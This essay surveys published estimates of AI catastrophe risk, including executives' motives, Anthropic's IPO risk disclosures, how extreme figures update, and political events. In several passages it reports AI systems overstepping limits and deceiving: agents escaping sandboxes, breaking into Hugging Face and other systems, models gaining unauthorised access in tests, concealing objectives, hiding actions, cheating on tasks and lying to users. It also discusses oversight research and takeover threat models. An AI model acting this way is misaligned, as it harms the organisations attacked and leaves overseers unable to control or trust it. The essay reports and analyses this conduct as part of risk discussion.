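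A second version of the charge is that frightened governments might write rules only the largest companies can meet, which would concentrate power. Amodei angrily rejected the claim, attributed to Huang, that he wanted to control the industry, calling it an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Altman conceded to *Vanity Fair* that some people use extinction as an excuse for concentrating power, but said that this doesn't make the risk go away. He's right about that, but his statement isn't evidence of his motives, because someone using the excuse would say the same thing.

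Some evidence supports the critics. Talking about existential risk has helped Anthropic stand out from its rivals for five years, according to The State of AI, a little-known news site. Coxon joined the company for its reputation on safety, which suggests that the warnings help it recruit.

Other evidence suggests that the warnings are not advertising. Investors don't seem to be buying because of them. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, found it "telling" that Anthropic's founder had put a number on the danger, but was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about ordinary security failures that cost money, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Hubinger also admitted in his post that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which would be a strange thing to advertise. Coxon urged researchers at the AI companies,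 including his former colleagues, to consider whether to continue their work, which is unlikely to help the companies recruit (Fortune, 2026).

The heads of AI companies don't give the highest probabilities of catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks (more than 80%), Daniel Kokotajlo (70% to 80%) and Geoffrey Irving (about 50%) don't run AI companies, and all three give higher numbers than Amodei and Musk. This is evidence against the idea that people began publishing these probabilities to sell AI, because the people selling it would then be expected to give the highest ones. Executives could still be exaggerating, since someone who privately believed 5% could say 25% and still look moderate next to Hendrycks.

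Amodei replied in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that everyone assumes both the optimists and the pessimists are exaggerating and nobody asks, "Well, what if they're right?" That doesn't answer the charge about motives. Axios provides a better answer in the same article, where it counts at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology and so had less reason to advertise them.

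### Numbers as reassurance

The opposite suspicion is that executives play the danger down. Altman's "very low" fits it well. He said it while visiting Washington to discuss AI policy and OpenAI's next models with lawmakers and officials, who might have received him less warmly if he had given a figure such as 15%. Refusing to give a number also helps him, because nobody can later hold him to one or point out that it has gone up.

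His later statements fit less well with the idea that he was only trying to calm people down. Within two months he told a business magazine that it was the wrong time for a share listing, and he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He may have been responding to a public that was already frightened, in which case sounding untroubled would have been riskier.

Altman and Amodei sell similar products to similar customers, yet Altman refuses to give a probability of catastrophe while Amodei puts it at 25%. Commercial pressure may influence both of them, but it can't by itself explain the gap. Differences in temperament or opinion seem at least as likely to explain it.

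### What Anthropic told its investors

American companies must warn investors about serious risks before they sell shares to the public. In its prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan reports. Semafor had published a similar warning as a joke six weeks earlier, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), with the words "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

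Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or 28%. The filing from Musk's company SpaceX had 38 out of more than 250, or at most 15%. The heads of the two companies give similar probabilities of catastrophe in interviews, but Anthropic gave risk nearly twice as large a share of its filing. Page counts are weak evidence, though, because most pages in any such filing cover subjects like competition and debt.

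The State of AI argues that Anthropic's prospectus deserves more trust than an interview, because management can be held legally liable for its contents. That is true of its specific claims. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also admitted that its returns on safety spending were unclear, as The Straits Times had reported from a draft (*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). Investors could sue over either statement if it turned out to be false.

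The argument is much weaker for extinction. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because a warning protects them if the risk comes true. The phrase "could pose" is compatible with any probability above zero. No shareholders would survive an extinction to sue, so the threat of liability can't make anyone more honest about that risk. Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident applies only to disasters that insurers and claimants survive.

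Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". If that happens, Amodei will be basing his future estimates of the risk on worse evidence than he had in 2025.

Mills points out that the listing also adds pressure from shareholders, who may want better models faster than Anthropic can make them safe. This could raise the actual risk while giving Amodei a reason to sound calmer about it.

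### Leaders and their own researchers

If heads of AI companies slant their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, those estimates should be consistently higher or consistently lower than their safety researchers' estimates. Few pairs of estimates are comparable enough to check this.

| Company | Leader | Colleague | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, September 2025: 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Joe Carlsmith, November 2025: "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's entire future | Two months apart, similar outcomes, no deadlines |
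| Anthropic | The same | Hubinger, September 2026: more than 10% for extinction within ten years | A year apart, different outcomes and horizons |
| OpenAI | Altman, July 2026: "very low" for AI wiping out humanity | Christiano, September 2026: 15% for irreversible loss of control within three years | Six weeks apart, different outcomes |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, February 2024: above zero | Neel Nanda, 2026: 10% or more for extinction | Over two years apart, and no number from Hassabis |

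Amodei and Carlsmith are the closest match, and their figures are consistent because Amodei's 25% falls within Carlsmith's double-digit range. Carlsmith gave his figure while announcing his move to Anthropic, so working there had not yet influenced him, though he may have chosen the company partly because its leaders shared his worries. Hubinger's figure is also compatible with that of Amodei, his boss, but it is only a lower bound, so Hubinger could be much more worried.

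The gap at OpenAI looks larger. Christiano is a director of the company, not a member of its staff, but he has thought about the question for longer than almost anyone there. In 2023 he expected about half of AI takeovers to kill most people. If he still did in September 2026, his 15% for loss of control would imply a roughly 7% chance that most people die within three years. Few people would call that "very low". But Altman was asked about everyone dying, which is less likely than most people dying, and he may think Christiano is wrong. Jan Leike accepted a range of 10% to 90% in 2023 while he was working on alignment at OpenAI, and even 10% is hard to reconcile with Altman's answer three years later.

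## Figures near zero and near certainty that did not move

People who put the risk near zero or near 100% have hardly changed their figures since 2023. The events of 2026 don't seem to have changed them either, although AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and AI produced many mathematical proofs. Some of this is arithmetic, because even strong new evidence changes a probability close to 0% or 100% by very few percentage points, though each camp tends to call the other stubborn. Many of the figures are also old, so nobody knows what the people who gave them would say today.

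The last column shows how strong a piece of evidence would have to be to move each person to 50%, as the number of times more likely the evidence is if the opposite view is true than if their own is.

| Person | Figure | Date | What it covers | Evidence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | By April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity | Over 9,999 times |
| Marc Andreessen | 0% | March 2024 | Not defined | No evidence is enough |
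| Grady Booch | About 0% | July 2023 | Not defined | Impossible to say |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | About 1% | Late 2023 | Catastrophic AI takeover | 99 times |
| Connor Leahy | 90% or more | November 2024 | Not defined | At least 9 times |
| Max Tegmark | Over 90% | April 2025 | Loss of control, if there is a race to AGI | Over 9 times |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Undated | Not defined | Over 19 times |
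| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | June 2024 | AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years | 999 times |

### Yann LeCun: less likely than an asteroid

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. He has also called it less likely than an asteroid doing so, which is a much stronger claim. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at about 1 in a million. LeCun probably had neither number exactly in mind, since he regards every such figure as a wild guess.

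His main reason is that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave people the drive to survive and to dominate others, but that AI never had to evolve. He also thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build safety rules into whatever replaces them.

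His claim about language models looks weaker after the mathematical results of autumn 2026. His claim about drives is harder to settle. Worried researchers expect that training a system to get results will produce drives similar to those produced by evolution, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and has more resources.

LeCun gave no number in his most recent interview. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction instead. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports the two remarks separately. Someone compiling estimates from the headline alone could lower LeCun's figure from "below 0.01%" to 0%, but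 a person who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 might not worry about it at all either.

LeCun seems to have thought about the incidents. He told Forlini that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did exactly what people had asked of them, and that OpenAI's sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". If bad engineering would have let the agents out whether or not AI threatens humanity in the long run, the break-in is not evidence about extinction, and he is right not to change his figure.

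But he also said that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher had just named the same weakness as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". Knowing that an accident was preventable is reassuring only if people prevent the next one. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing a different kind of AI, so, like the heads of other AI companies, he has a commercial interest in how people see the leading models.

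### Marc Andreessen and Grady Booch: zero

Andreessen had explained his view in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is computer code that people build, own and control, and that it will no more come alive and want to kill anyone than a toaster will. He also complained that people who predict doom can't say what would prove them wrong. If he means his own 0% literally, the same complaint applies to it. He more likely means that he rejects the premise, in which case readers can't infer from the number how he would respond to a surprising event.

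Booch compared his p(doom) to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him. A small room contains about 10^26 oxygen molecules, each equally likely to be in either half of the room at any moment. The chance that all of them are in the left half at once is roughly (1/2)^(10^26), a decimal point followed by about thirty trillion trillion zeros, and the chance that they are all in one corner is even smaller.

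Booch's comparison with oxygen is a joke, since nobody can be that sure of anything about the future of software, but he is clearly serious that the risk is negligible. Early in 2023 he had also predicted that AGI would not arrive in his readers' lifetimes. The progress of 2026 is a reason to ask him about that prediction again, and his answer would be more informative than the comparison.

### Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope: about 1%

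Machine learning researchers Belrose and Pope made a much more detailed case for a low figure in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, where they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

They point out that researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network and rerun it repeatedly, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts the whole network towards the behaviour that developers reward, so they think hidden motives have little room to develop. Evolution is a much cruder process, yet it reliably gave people feelings such as affection for their children. They also expect AI to learn human values before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, because its training data is full of people's moral judgements.

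In February 2024 Belrose and Pope put the chance that an AI's scheming, in the sense of faking good behaviour during training, emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. They were answering a common argument that training will probably produce a faker, because vastly more possible goals would lead an AI to fake good behaviour than would match what its developers want. They replied that, by similar counting, one would expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, because there are vastly more ways to do that than to learn the real pattern. In practice, the networks usually learn the pattern.

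A figure of 1% isn't very extreme and, as Ord argued, is closer to 10% than it looks. Some evidence from 2026 bears directly on the argument for it, including the test in which an agent running on Claude hid what it had done, and Anthropic's admission that its models had become better at concealing their objectives. The friendliness of most language models supports the argument. Because the argument can be checked against how AI systems behave today, a new figure from the two people who made it would be more useful than one from Andreessen or Booch. Neither of the two appears in the main public lists, so a reader of those lists would see the jokes at the low end and miss the argument.

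### Critics who gave no number

Other critics can easily be mistaken for putting the probability at 0%. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks. The science writer Philip Ball sounds more dismissive in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, where he calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself imposed. But his claim is about the story's origin, and companies can have selfish reasons for spreading a true story. Harford objects to making up a number at all, which doesn't imply that the right number is small.

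LeCun has at different times given a probability of AI catastrophe, called every such figure a guess, and said only that he isn't worried.

The developer of the speech-generating website 15.ai, known as 15, is one of the few people to have restated a low figure after the summer's events. In a post on X on 9 September 2026, 15 gave a p(doom) below 1% and said it hadn't changed much, despite an impressive AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The next day, 15 specified that the figure was for human extinction from AI by 2100, and explained that people would always find ways to intervene. Most of the famous figures come with less detail than these two short posts provide.

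### Eliezer Yudkowsky: over 95%

Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about powerful AI for about 20 years. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". Kraus (2025) finds in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky's pessimism has been stable since then.

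The probabilities attributed to Yudkowsky are less stable than his pessimism. In a March 2023 list, Scott Alexander guessed that Yudkowsky was above 90%, and public lists now give over 95%. In a September 2025 profile, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, a *New York Times* reporter wrote that Yudkowsky told him 99.5% when they first met. That meeting could have taken place long before the profile, so the figure may not date from 2025. The odds of catastrophe are 9 to 1 at 90% and 199 to 1 at 99.5%, which is 22 times higher. In a video, Geoffrey Hinton attributed 99.999% to Yudkowsky, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* rejects that figure as "an insane degree of confidence".

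Some of these figures may assume that someone builds superintelligence, which could explain much of this spread. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in their book that everyone will die if anybody builds it "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by The Decoder). If Yudkowsky put the danger at 99.5% under that condition, and the chance that nobody ever builds such a system at 4%, his unconditional figure would be about 95.5% (0.96 × 99.5%), and he could honestly give either number.

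Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* notes that the book Yudkowsky co-wrote doesn't offer slower development as a way to avoid catastrophe. Paul Christiano's estimate falls considerably if developers slow down, but Yudkowsky's would fall mainly if they stopped.

Soares may not disagree with his co-author, although he sounds far less certain. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. This figure covers only ten years, so it depends on how soon somebody builds superintelligence. Someone who was certain that superintelligence would kill everyone at once, and 60% confident that it would arrive within ten years, would put the risk for the decade at 60%.

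Soares stopped paying into his 401(k), the American retirement account mentioned in the headline, about ten years ago. This suggests that he means what he says, but it doesn't show that his probability has stayed the same, since saving for old age could look pointless whether he put the chance of catastrophe at 60% or 95%.

Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post published on the book's first anniversary. They describe agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July, with swarms coordinating to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. They too had looked at the new evidence, and they took it as a sign of what they had warned about.

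Yudkowsky also has little practical reason to refine his number. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. If so, it hardly matters for his campaign whether the right figure is 85% or 95%.

### Roman Yampolskiy, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark

Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible, while most other worried researchers think it is very hard. He compares a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the superintelligence would have to avoid every fatal mistake forever, even as it kept changing itself and some people tried to misuse it.

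Three months after he posted his 99.999999%, *Business Insider* reported his estimate as 99.9%, which public lists describe as covering the next hundred years. He uses the extra nines for emphasis, so the lower figure surely doesn't reflect a change of mind, and nobody reported it as one. Taken literally, it would cut his odds of doom by a factor of 100,000, a much larger change than any other since 2020.

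Even 99.9% is hard to take literally as an unconditional probability. Someone who gives a lasting worldwide ban on superintelligence a 1% chance of success, and thinks humanity would be safe under it, can't consistently put the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI, gave a figure of 90% or more on a podcast in November 2024. *The Compendium*, which he co-wrote that autumn, argues that companies are racing to build AI that nobody knows how to control, and that solving alignment would take a far larger scientific effort than anyone is making. Both arguments are about the current course of AI development, which he campaigns to change, so his figure probably assumes that this course continues.

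On 30 April 2025, Tegmark posted that if there is a race to AGI, the probability that it ends in people losing control of Earth is over 90%. He named this probability the Compton constant after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere.

Tegmark could also cite *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper he co-wrote with Joshua Engels and others, which used simple games to study how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. The researchers rated the systems on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. At the same gap between AI systems, the researchers estimated that supervision would succeed at most about 52% of the time. Getting from these games to a probability of catastrophe takes a lot of further judgement, but if Tegmark's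 critics found a method that succeeded 99% of the time across much larger gaps, he would have a clear reason to lower his figure.

The listed figures for Leahy, Tegmark, Yampolskiy, Andreessen and Booch all date from before the summer of 2026, so including them in a current list is not evidence that the year's events left the five men's estimates unchanged.

### Why extreme figures barely move

For LeCun to move from 0.01% to 10%, his odds would have to rise from 1:9,999 to 1:9. That would take evidence about 1,100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. For Yudkowsky to move from 95% to 50%, his odds would have to fall from 19:1 to 1:1, which would take evidence 19 times more likely if the danger isn't real than if it is.

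LeCun put the probability of AI catastrophe below 0.01%, and Yudkowsky put it above 95%. Both figures are bounds, so either man's actual estimate could be more extreme, but on the published numbers LeCun is claiming far more certainty. To move from 0.01% to 50%, he would need evidence 9,999 times likelier if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. To move from 95% to 50%, Yudkowsky would need evidence 19 times likelier if catastrophe is not coming. An estimate of 5% is as far from even odds as Yudkowsky's 95%, and few people call 5% extreme. It was the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The equivalent of LeCun's 0.01% on the other side is 99.99%.

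Weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. Ten independent findings, each twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, would together multiply the odds that it is real by 1,024. But ten break-ins by similar agents in one summer aren't independent, because one flaw in how a company trains or contains its agents could cause them all.

Suppose several people agree that an incident is three times likelier if the danger is real. Their figures would change like this:

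| Before | After | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 |
| 99.9% | 99.97% | 0.07 |

Evidence that tripled the odds of catastrophe would raise an estimate of 10% to 25%, one of 0.01% to about 0.03%, and one of 95% to about 98.3%. The first change would attract attention, but the person at 0.03% could still say they weren't worried, and a published figure of "over 95%" would still be true. An unchanged figure at either end is therefore much weaker evidence of a closed mind than an unchanged figure in the middle.

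Holding such a figure requires great confidence in the argument for it, though. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument implies a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than that probability. Suppose the risk from AI is zero if LeCun's arguments are right and 10% if they are wrong. For his estimate to stay below 0.01%, he must be more than 99.9% sure they are right.

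The same test applies to figures near certainty. Suppose doom is certain if the pessimists' arguments are right and 50% likely if they are wrong. Then a figure of 95% requires 90% confidence in the arguments, which a person might reasonably have after 20 years of thinking about them. A figure of 99.9% requires 99.8% confidence. A figure of 99.999999% requires the chance of a mistake in the arguments to be 1 in 50 million, and philosophers and computer scientists find mistakes in each other's impossibility arguments far more often than that.

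### Conviction, figure of speech or an old answer

A figure may stay the same because the person is confident in an argument that events haven't weakened. The person may also never have meant the number literally, or may not have looked at the question again. Public lists don't give the reason, but asking the person a few follow-up questions could reveal it.

If a stated probability is a figure of speech, it should change wildly when someone asks for it in another form, as Yampolskiy's nines did. Someone who says 0.01% and then agrees that the risk is about the same as from an asteroid did not mean the number literally. Someone reporting a real belief should also give a different answer under a different condition. Yudkowsky's figure should fall sharply if the question assumes a lasting worldwide ban. If it didn't, he would be expressing a mood, not a probability estimate.

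The dates and examples in people's statements can show whether they have reconsidered their estimate. LeCun and Yudkowsky both discussed the break-ins of 2026, so their positions aren't just old answers they never revisited, but Andreessen's and Booch's might be.

LeCun's and Yudkowsky's convictions are harder to test because each can explain almost anything short of the final outcome. LeCun can blame an agent's misbehaviour on poor engineering, and Yudkowsky can say that a well-behaved model isn't yet capable enough for its behaviour to matter. Either explanation may be true, but someone who always has one available will never see evidence they would consider even twice as likely if the other view were right.

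The remedy is to ask for forecasts of nearer events. LeCun, for example, could estimate the probability that agents will escape within two years from a sandbox he considers well designed. Suppose he said 1%, but accepted that it would be 50% if the worried researchers were right. An escape should then multiply his odds of catastrophe by 50, raising his probability from 0.01% to about 0.5%. That is still low, but he would have to revise his estimate of "below 0.01%".

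Suppose Yudkowsky agreed that a system was well above human level, and gave it a 2% chance of running for five years without trying to take over if his argument is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Five years without an attempt would then cut his odds that the argument is right by a factor of 20, lowering his probability from 95% to about 49%. But if he is right, most people who run this test would die before they could record the result.

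Showing forecasters each other's arguments may not bring their estimates closer together. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3.9% among AI experts. A reader's comment on the podcast The Studies Show quotes the organisers as finding "little convergence" even after participants had seen the other side's views. The participants had looked at the question, so their disagreement must have come from how they interpreted the evidence.

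### Timothy Gowers looks again

Gowers said that until recently he had been much more anxious about climate change than about extinction from AI, although he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about AI far less than they had.

In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, who had wanted a well-known scientist to question him. Gowers thinks it never appeared probably because he offered little beyond the first objections that occur to anyone, though the recording also had sound problems. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everybody. Andreessen made much the same point when he compared AI to a toaster. The standard reply is that a system can act as if it had a desire without feeling one, as a chess program does when it defends its queen.

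Gowers calls objections like his "layer-1 arguments". The second layer is the common replies, the third is the answers to those replies, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat an objection that others answered long ago, and he realized he had been doing the same with AI.

He also says he hadn't looked because he feared he might come to believe in a large risk, and would then have to do something about it or be unable to look his one-year-old grandson in the face. He compares this to never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, after somebody told him that anyone who read it would become a vegetarian. Few critics would admit to such a motive, so it is impossible to know how many share it. Pessimists can also have reasons to avoid looking again, especially if they have built a career on a high figure or given up a pension because of one.

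Gowers changed his mind about looking into AI risk because of a request from a colleague, Jacob Tsimerman. Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. In September he set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and thought he should find out.

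He writes that he had been too lazy to read the details of the Hugging Face break-in, and so had missed some of its more disturbing aspects. At a conference dinner, another mathematician, Jessica Wang, gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He finished it within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected from its reviews.

Gowers now hopes to nudge others towards taking the problem seriously, but says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position on the risk. He has published no figure, either now or when he dismissed the danger, so a list of p(doom) values would not show his change of view.

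## Political and regulatory events given as reasons for revising

A researcher can reasonably raise or lower their p(doom) after an election without having learned anything new about AI, because the estimate depends partly on what they expect governments and companies to do.

Suppose somebody lists all the policies the world might follow, with no overlaps. Their overall probability is the sum, over those policies, of each policy's likelihood times the risk under it:

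P(catastrophe) = P(policy 1) × P(catastrophe under policy 1) + P(policy 2) × P(catastrophe under policy 2) + …

Tom, an invented researcher, considers only two policies. He puts the risk at 40% if companies race and 10% if an international agreement slows them down. He gives the agreement a 50% chance, so his p(doom) is 25% (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%). Then a party that opposes the agreement wins an election, and he lowers its chance to 20%. This raises his p(doom) to 34% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and multiplies his odds by about 1.5, though his view of the technology hasn't changed.

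The estimate rises by nine points because the chance of an agreement falls by 30 points and the risk is 30 points higher with a race than with an agreement (0.3 × 30 = 9). Political events therefore change estimates most among people who think policy makes a large difference to the risk. If someone puts the risk at 97% with a race and 92% with an agreement, the same election would raise their overall estimate by only 1.5 points.

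Political events can also change the risk under a policy. If Tom's government starts selling advanced chips to a rival country, he might decide that a race is now 45% likely to end in catastrophe, which would raise his total from 34% to 38%. An agreement could also reduce the risk less than he thought. In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant worried that a pause would let other developers catch up with the leaders, leaving less time for safety work at the end. If Tom shared that worry and raised his estimate of the risk under an agreement from 10% to 30%, an increase in the chance of an agreement from one fifth to one half would lower his total by three points instead of nine.

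A world that signs such an agreement is probably careful in other ways too, which may be part of why Tom's 10% is so low. An election that makes signing more likely won't necessarily make the world more careful in those other ways. Scott Alexander had a similar reason for not lowering his 20% when a pause began to look realistic.

### From 30% to 25% because governments woke up

Another participant in the forum discussion made the revision closest to Tom's, lowering their p(doom) from around 30% to around 25% in 2023. The main reason was that GPT-4 had caused governments to take AI seriously in a way this person hadn't predicted. Their forecast of when powerful AI would arrive hadn't changed, and the only GPT-4 ability that really surprised them was handling more than text. With Tom's two risks, the same fall would require the chance of an agreement to rise from one third to one half.

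This participant was about to join the UK's AI Safety Institute, so they may have been inclined to think well of government efforts. They had also become less worried about misaligned AI over the next five years and more worried about misuse, which could explain a little of the fall.

The participant who worried about pauses had also lowered their p(doom) because of a "dramatic shift in the Overton window", the range of policies that people treat as respectable. They called the decrease moderate because powerful AI now looked closer too, and they gave no numbers.

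Neither of them credited the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said its achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", but he didn't give a probability (Kinnard 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). Zvi Mowshowitz also called the summit a success in *On the UK Summit*, partly because it had pushed the biggest AI companies to set out their safety policies. He had put his p(doom) at 60% in August 2023, and his next known figure was higher.

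### Gary Marcus and Elon Musk

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, raised his figure in July 2025 largely because of one man. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he recalls telling Liron Shapira in May that AI might well cause a catastrophe but was very unlikely to kill everyone, because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. He considered extinction "vanishingly unlikely" then, but by July he put the probability at "maybe 3%".

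Marcus lists eleven things that somebody might need "to really screw up the planet". They include worldwide reach, devoted followers, leverage over governments, a widely used AI under poor control, and at least a reckless indifference to humanity. He had come to think that Musk had all eleven. He first became frightened when Musk said, at the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July, that he would want to be alive to see even a bad outcome.

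Marcus also cited other news from that week. Musk's company xAI couldn't stop Grok from producing antisemitic material, and Marcus concluded that xAI had either skipped the usual safety checks before release or done them poorly. The US Defense Department had begun using Grok anyway. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and there was almost no regulation to stop him.

In explaining his revised estimate of 3%, Marcus says the "current anti-regulatory regime" makes a reckless person more dangerous, whether that is Musk or somebody else. He cites no particular law or vote as a reason for the change. He also calls for liability, audits and international treaties, but does not give these proposals as reasons for it.

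The size of the rise is unclear because Marcus's post gives no earlier number. A rise to 3% would be threefold if "vanishingly unlikely" meant 1%, and about thirtyfold if it meant 0.1%.

### Zvi Mowshowitz: 70% in April and again in September

Mowshowitz gave a probability of 60% in August 2023 and 70% in April 2025. Public lists date the 70% to September 2025, but he had already stated it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?* that April. Between the two estimates, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Donald Trump won the presidency and repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and a summit in Paris focused less on safety than the one at Bletchley Park had.

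When Mowshowitz explained his ten-point increase to 70%, he cited OpenAI's new model o3, which lied to users and which the company released anyway, and people who seemed "determined not to solve" the problem of steering the future together. He named none of the events above, although in late 2024 he had discussed the veto and Trump's return in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's POV*.

He described that problem as a dilemma. If a few people control the most powerful AI, they could seize power permanently. If everybody has it, competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to their AI systems, until humans no longer control enough resources to survive. He thinks the risk is high under either policy, so a law that only moves the world from one towards the other does little to lower his estimate.

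He also said that his figure was not higher because he was uncertain about his own reasoning and because others were more optimistic. The 70% therefore already takes both into account, and the estimate from his own reasoning alone was presumably higher.

In September the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether the 70% had come down. Mowshowitz thought the bad news outweighed the good news that powerful AI now seemed somewhat further off, and this time he named policies, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. The White House had allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China and might allow a stronger one, the B30A, and he thought Nvidia had in effect captured American policy on chip exports. He complained that the Department of Energy was fighting wind and solar power, which would leave the country short of energy. He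 also thought there was growing evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less aligned.

His number stayed at 70%. He leaned towards a higher one, but not by enough to say 80%, and he doesn't think a p(doom) should be given to more than one significant figure. With that rounding, 70% covers everything from 65% to 75%, so his odds could rise by a factor of 1.6, about as much as they did between 60% and 70%, without changing the number he reports.

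Labenz usually agrees with him, but told listeners that on the H20 decision he either disagreed or was extremely uncertain. People can disagree about whether a given policy should raise the probability of catastrophe at all.

### Political news without a new number

The fight over Altman's job at OpenAI surprised almost everyone, but that didn't necessarily give forecasters a reason to revise their probabilities of catastrophe. In *What's My P(doom) in 2025?*, a private forecaster reviews what had changed in their thinking and calls the "OpenAI drama" "very unexpected but still permitted" by their view of the world. If such a fight was equally unlikely whether or not catastrophe is coming, it isn't evidence either way.

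The same forecaster had become more confident that humanity would lose control to superintelligence but lowered their answer on the prediction market, because the market's definition of doom excluded some of the futures they had in mind.

The midterm elections of November 2026 look much more relevant. Hashim (2026) says in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats' sweep made strong AI legislation much more likely. Voters also passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres, and Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) called the results a success for advocates of AI regulation in *AISN #85*. One campaign group that backs candidates who support AI regulation had won all six races in which it spent money.

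Even so, no researcher appears to have lowered a published figure because of the midterms. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote that newsletter, is still listed at more than 80%, a figure from 2023. If Tom had decided that the midterm result raised the chance of an agreement from one fifth back to one half, his estimate would have fallen from 34% to 25%.

There are decent reasons for not lowering an estimate. Congress had not yet passed a bill, Trump could veto one if it did, and American law doesn't bind China. AI was also improving very fast that month, which may have offset the good news. Paul Christiano, whose estimate of even odds applies only if developers race, said in November that the risk remained exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Some people may have lowered their estimates without announcing it.

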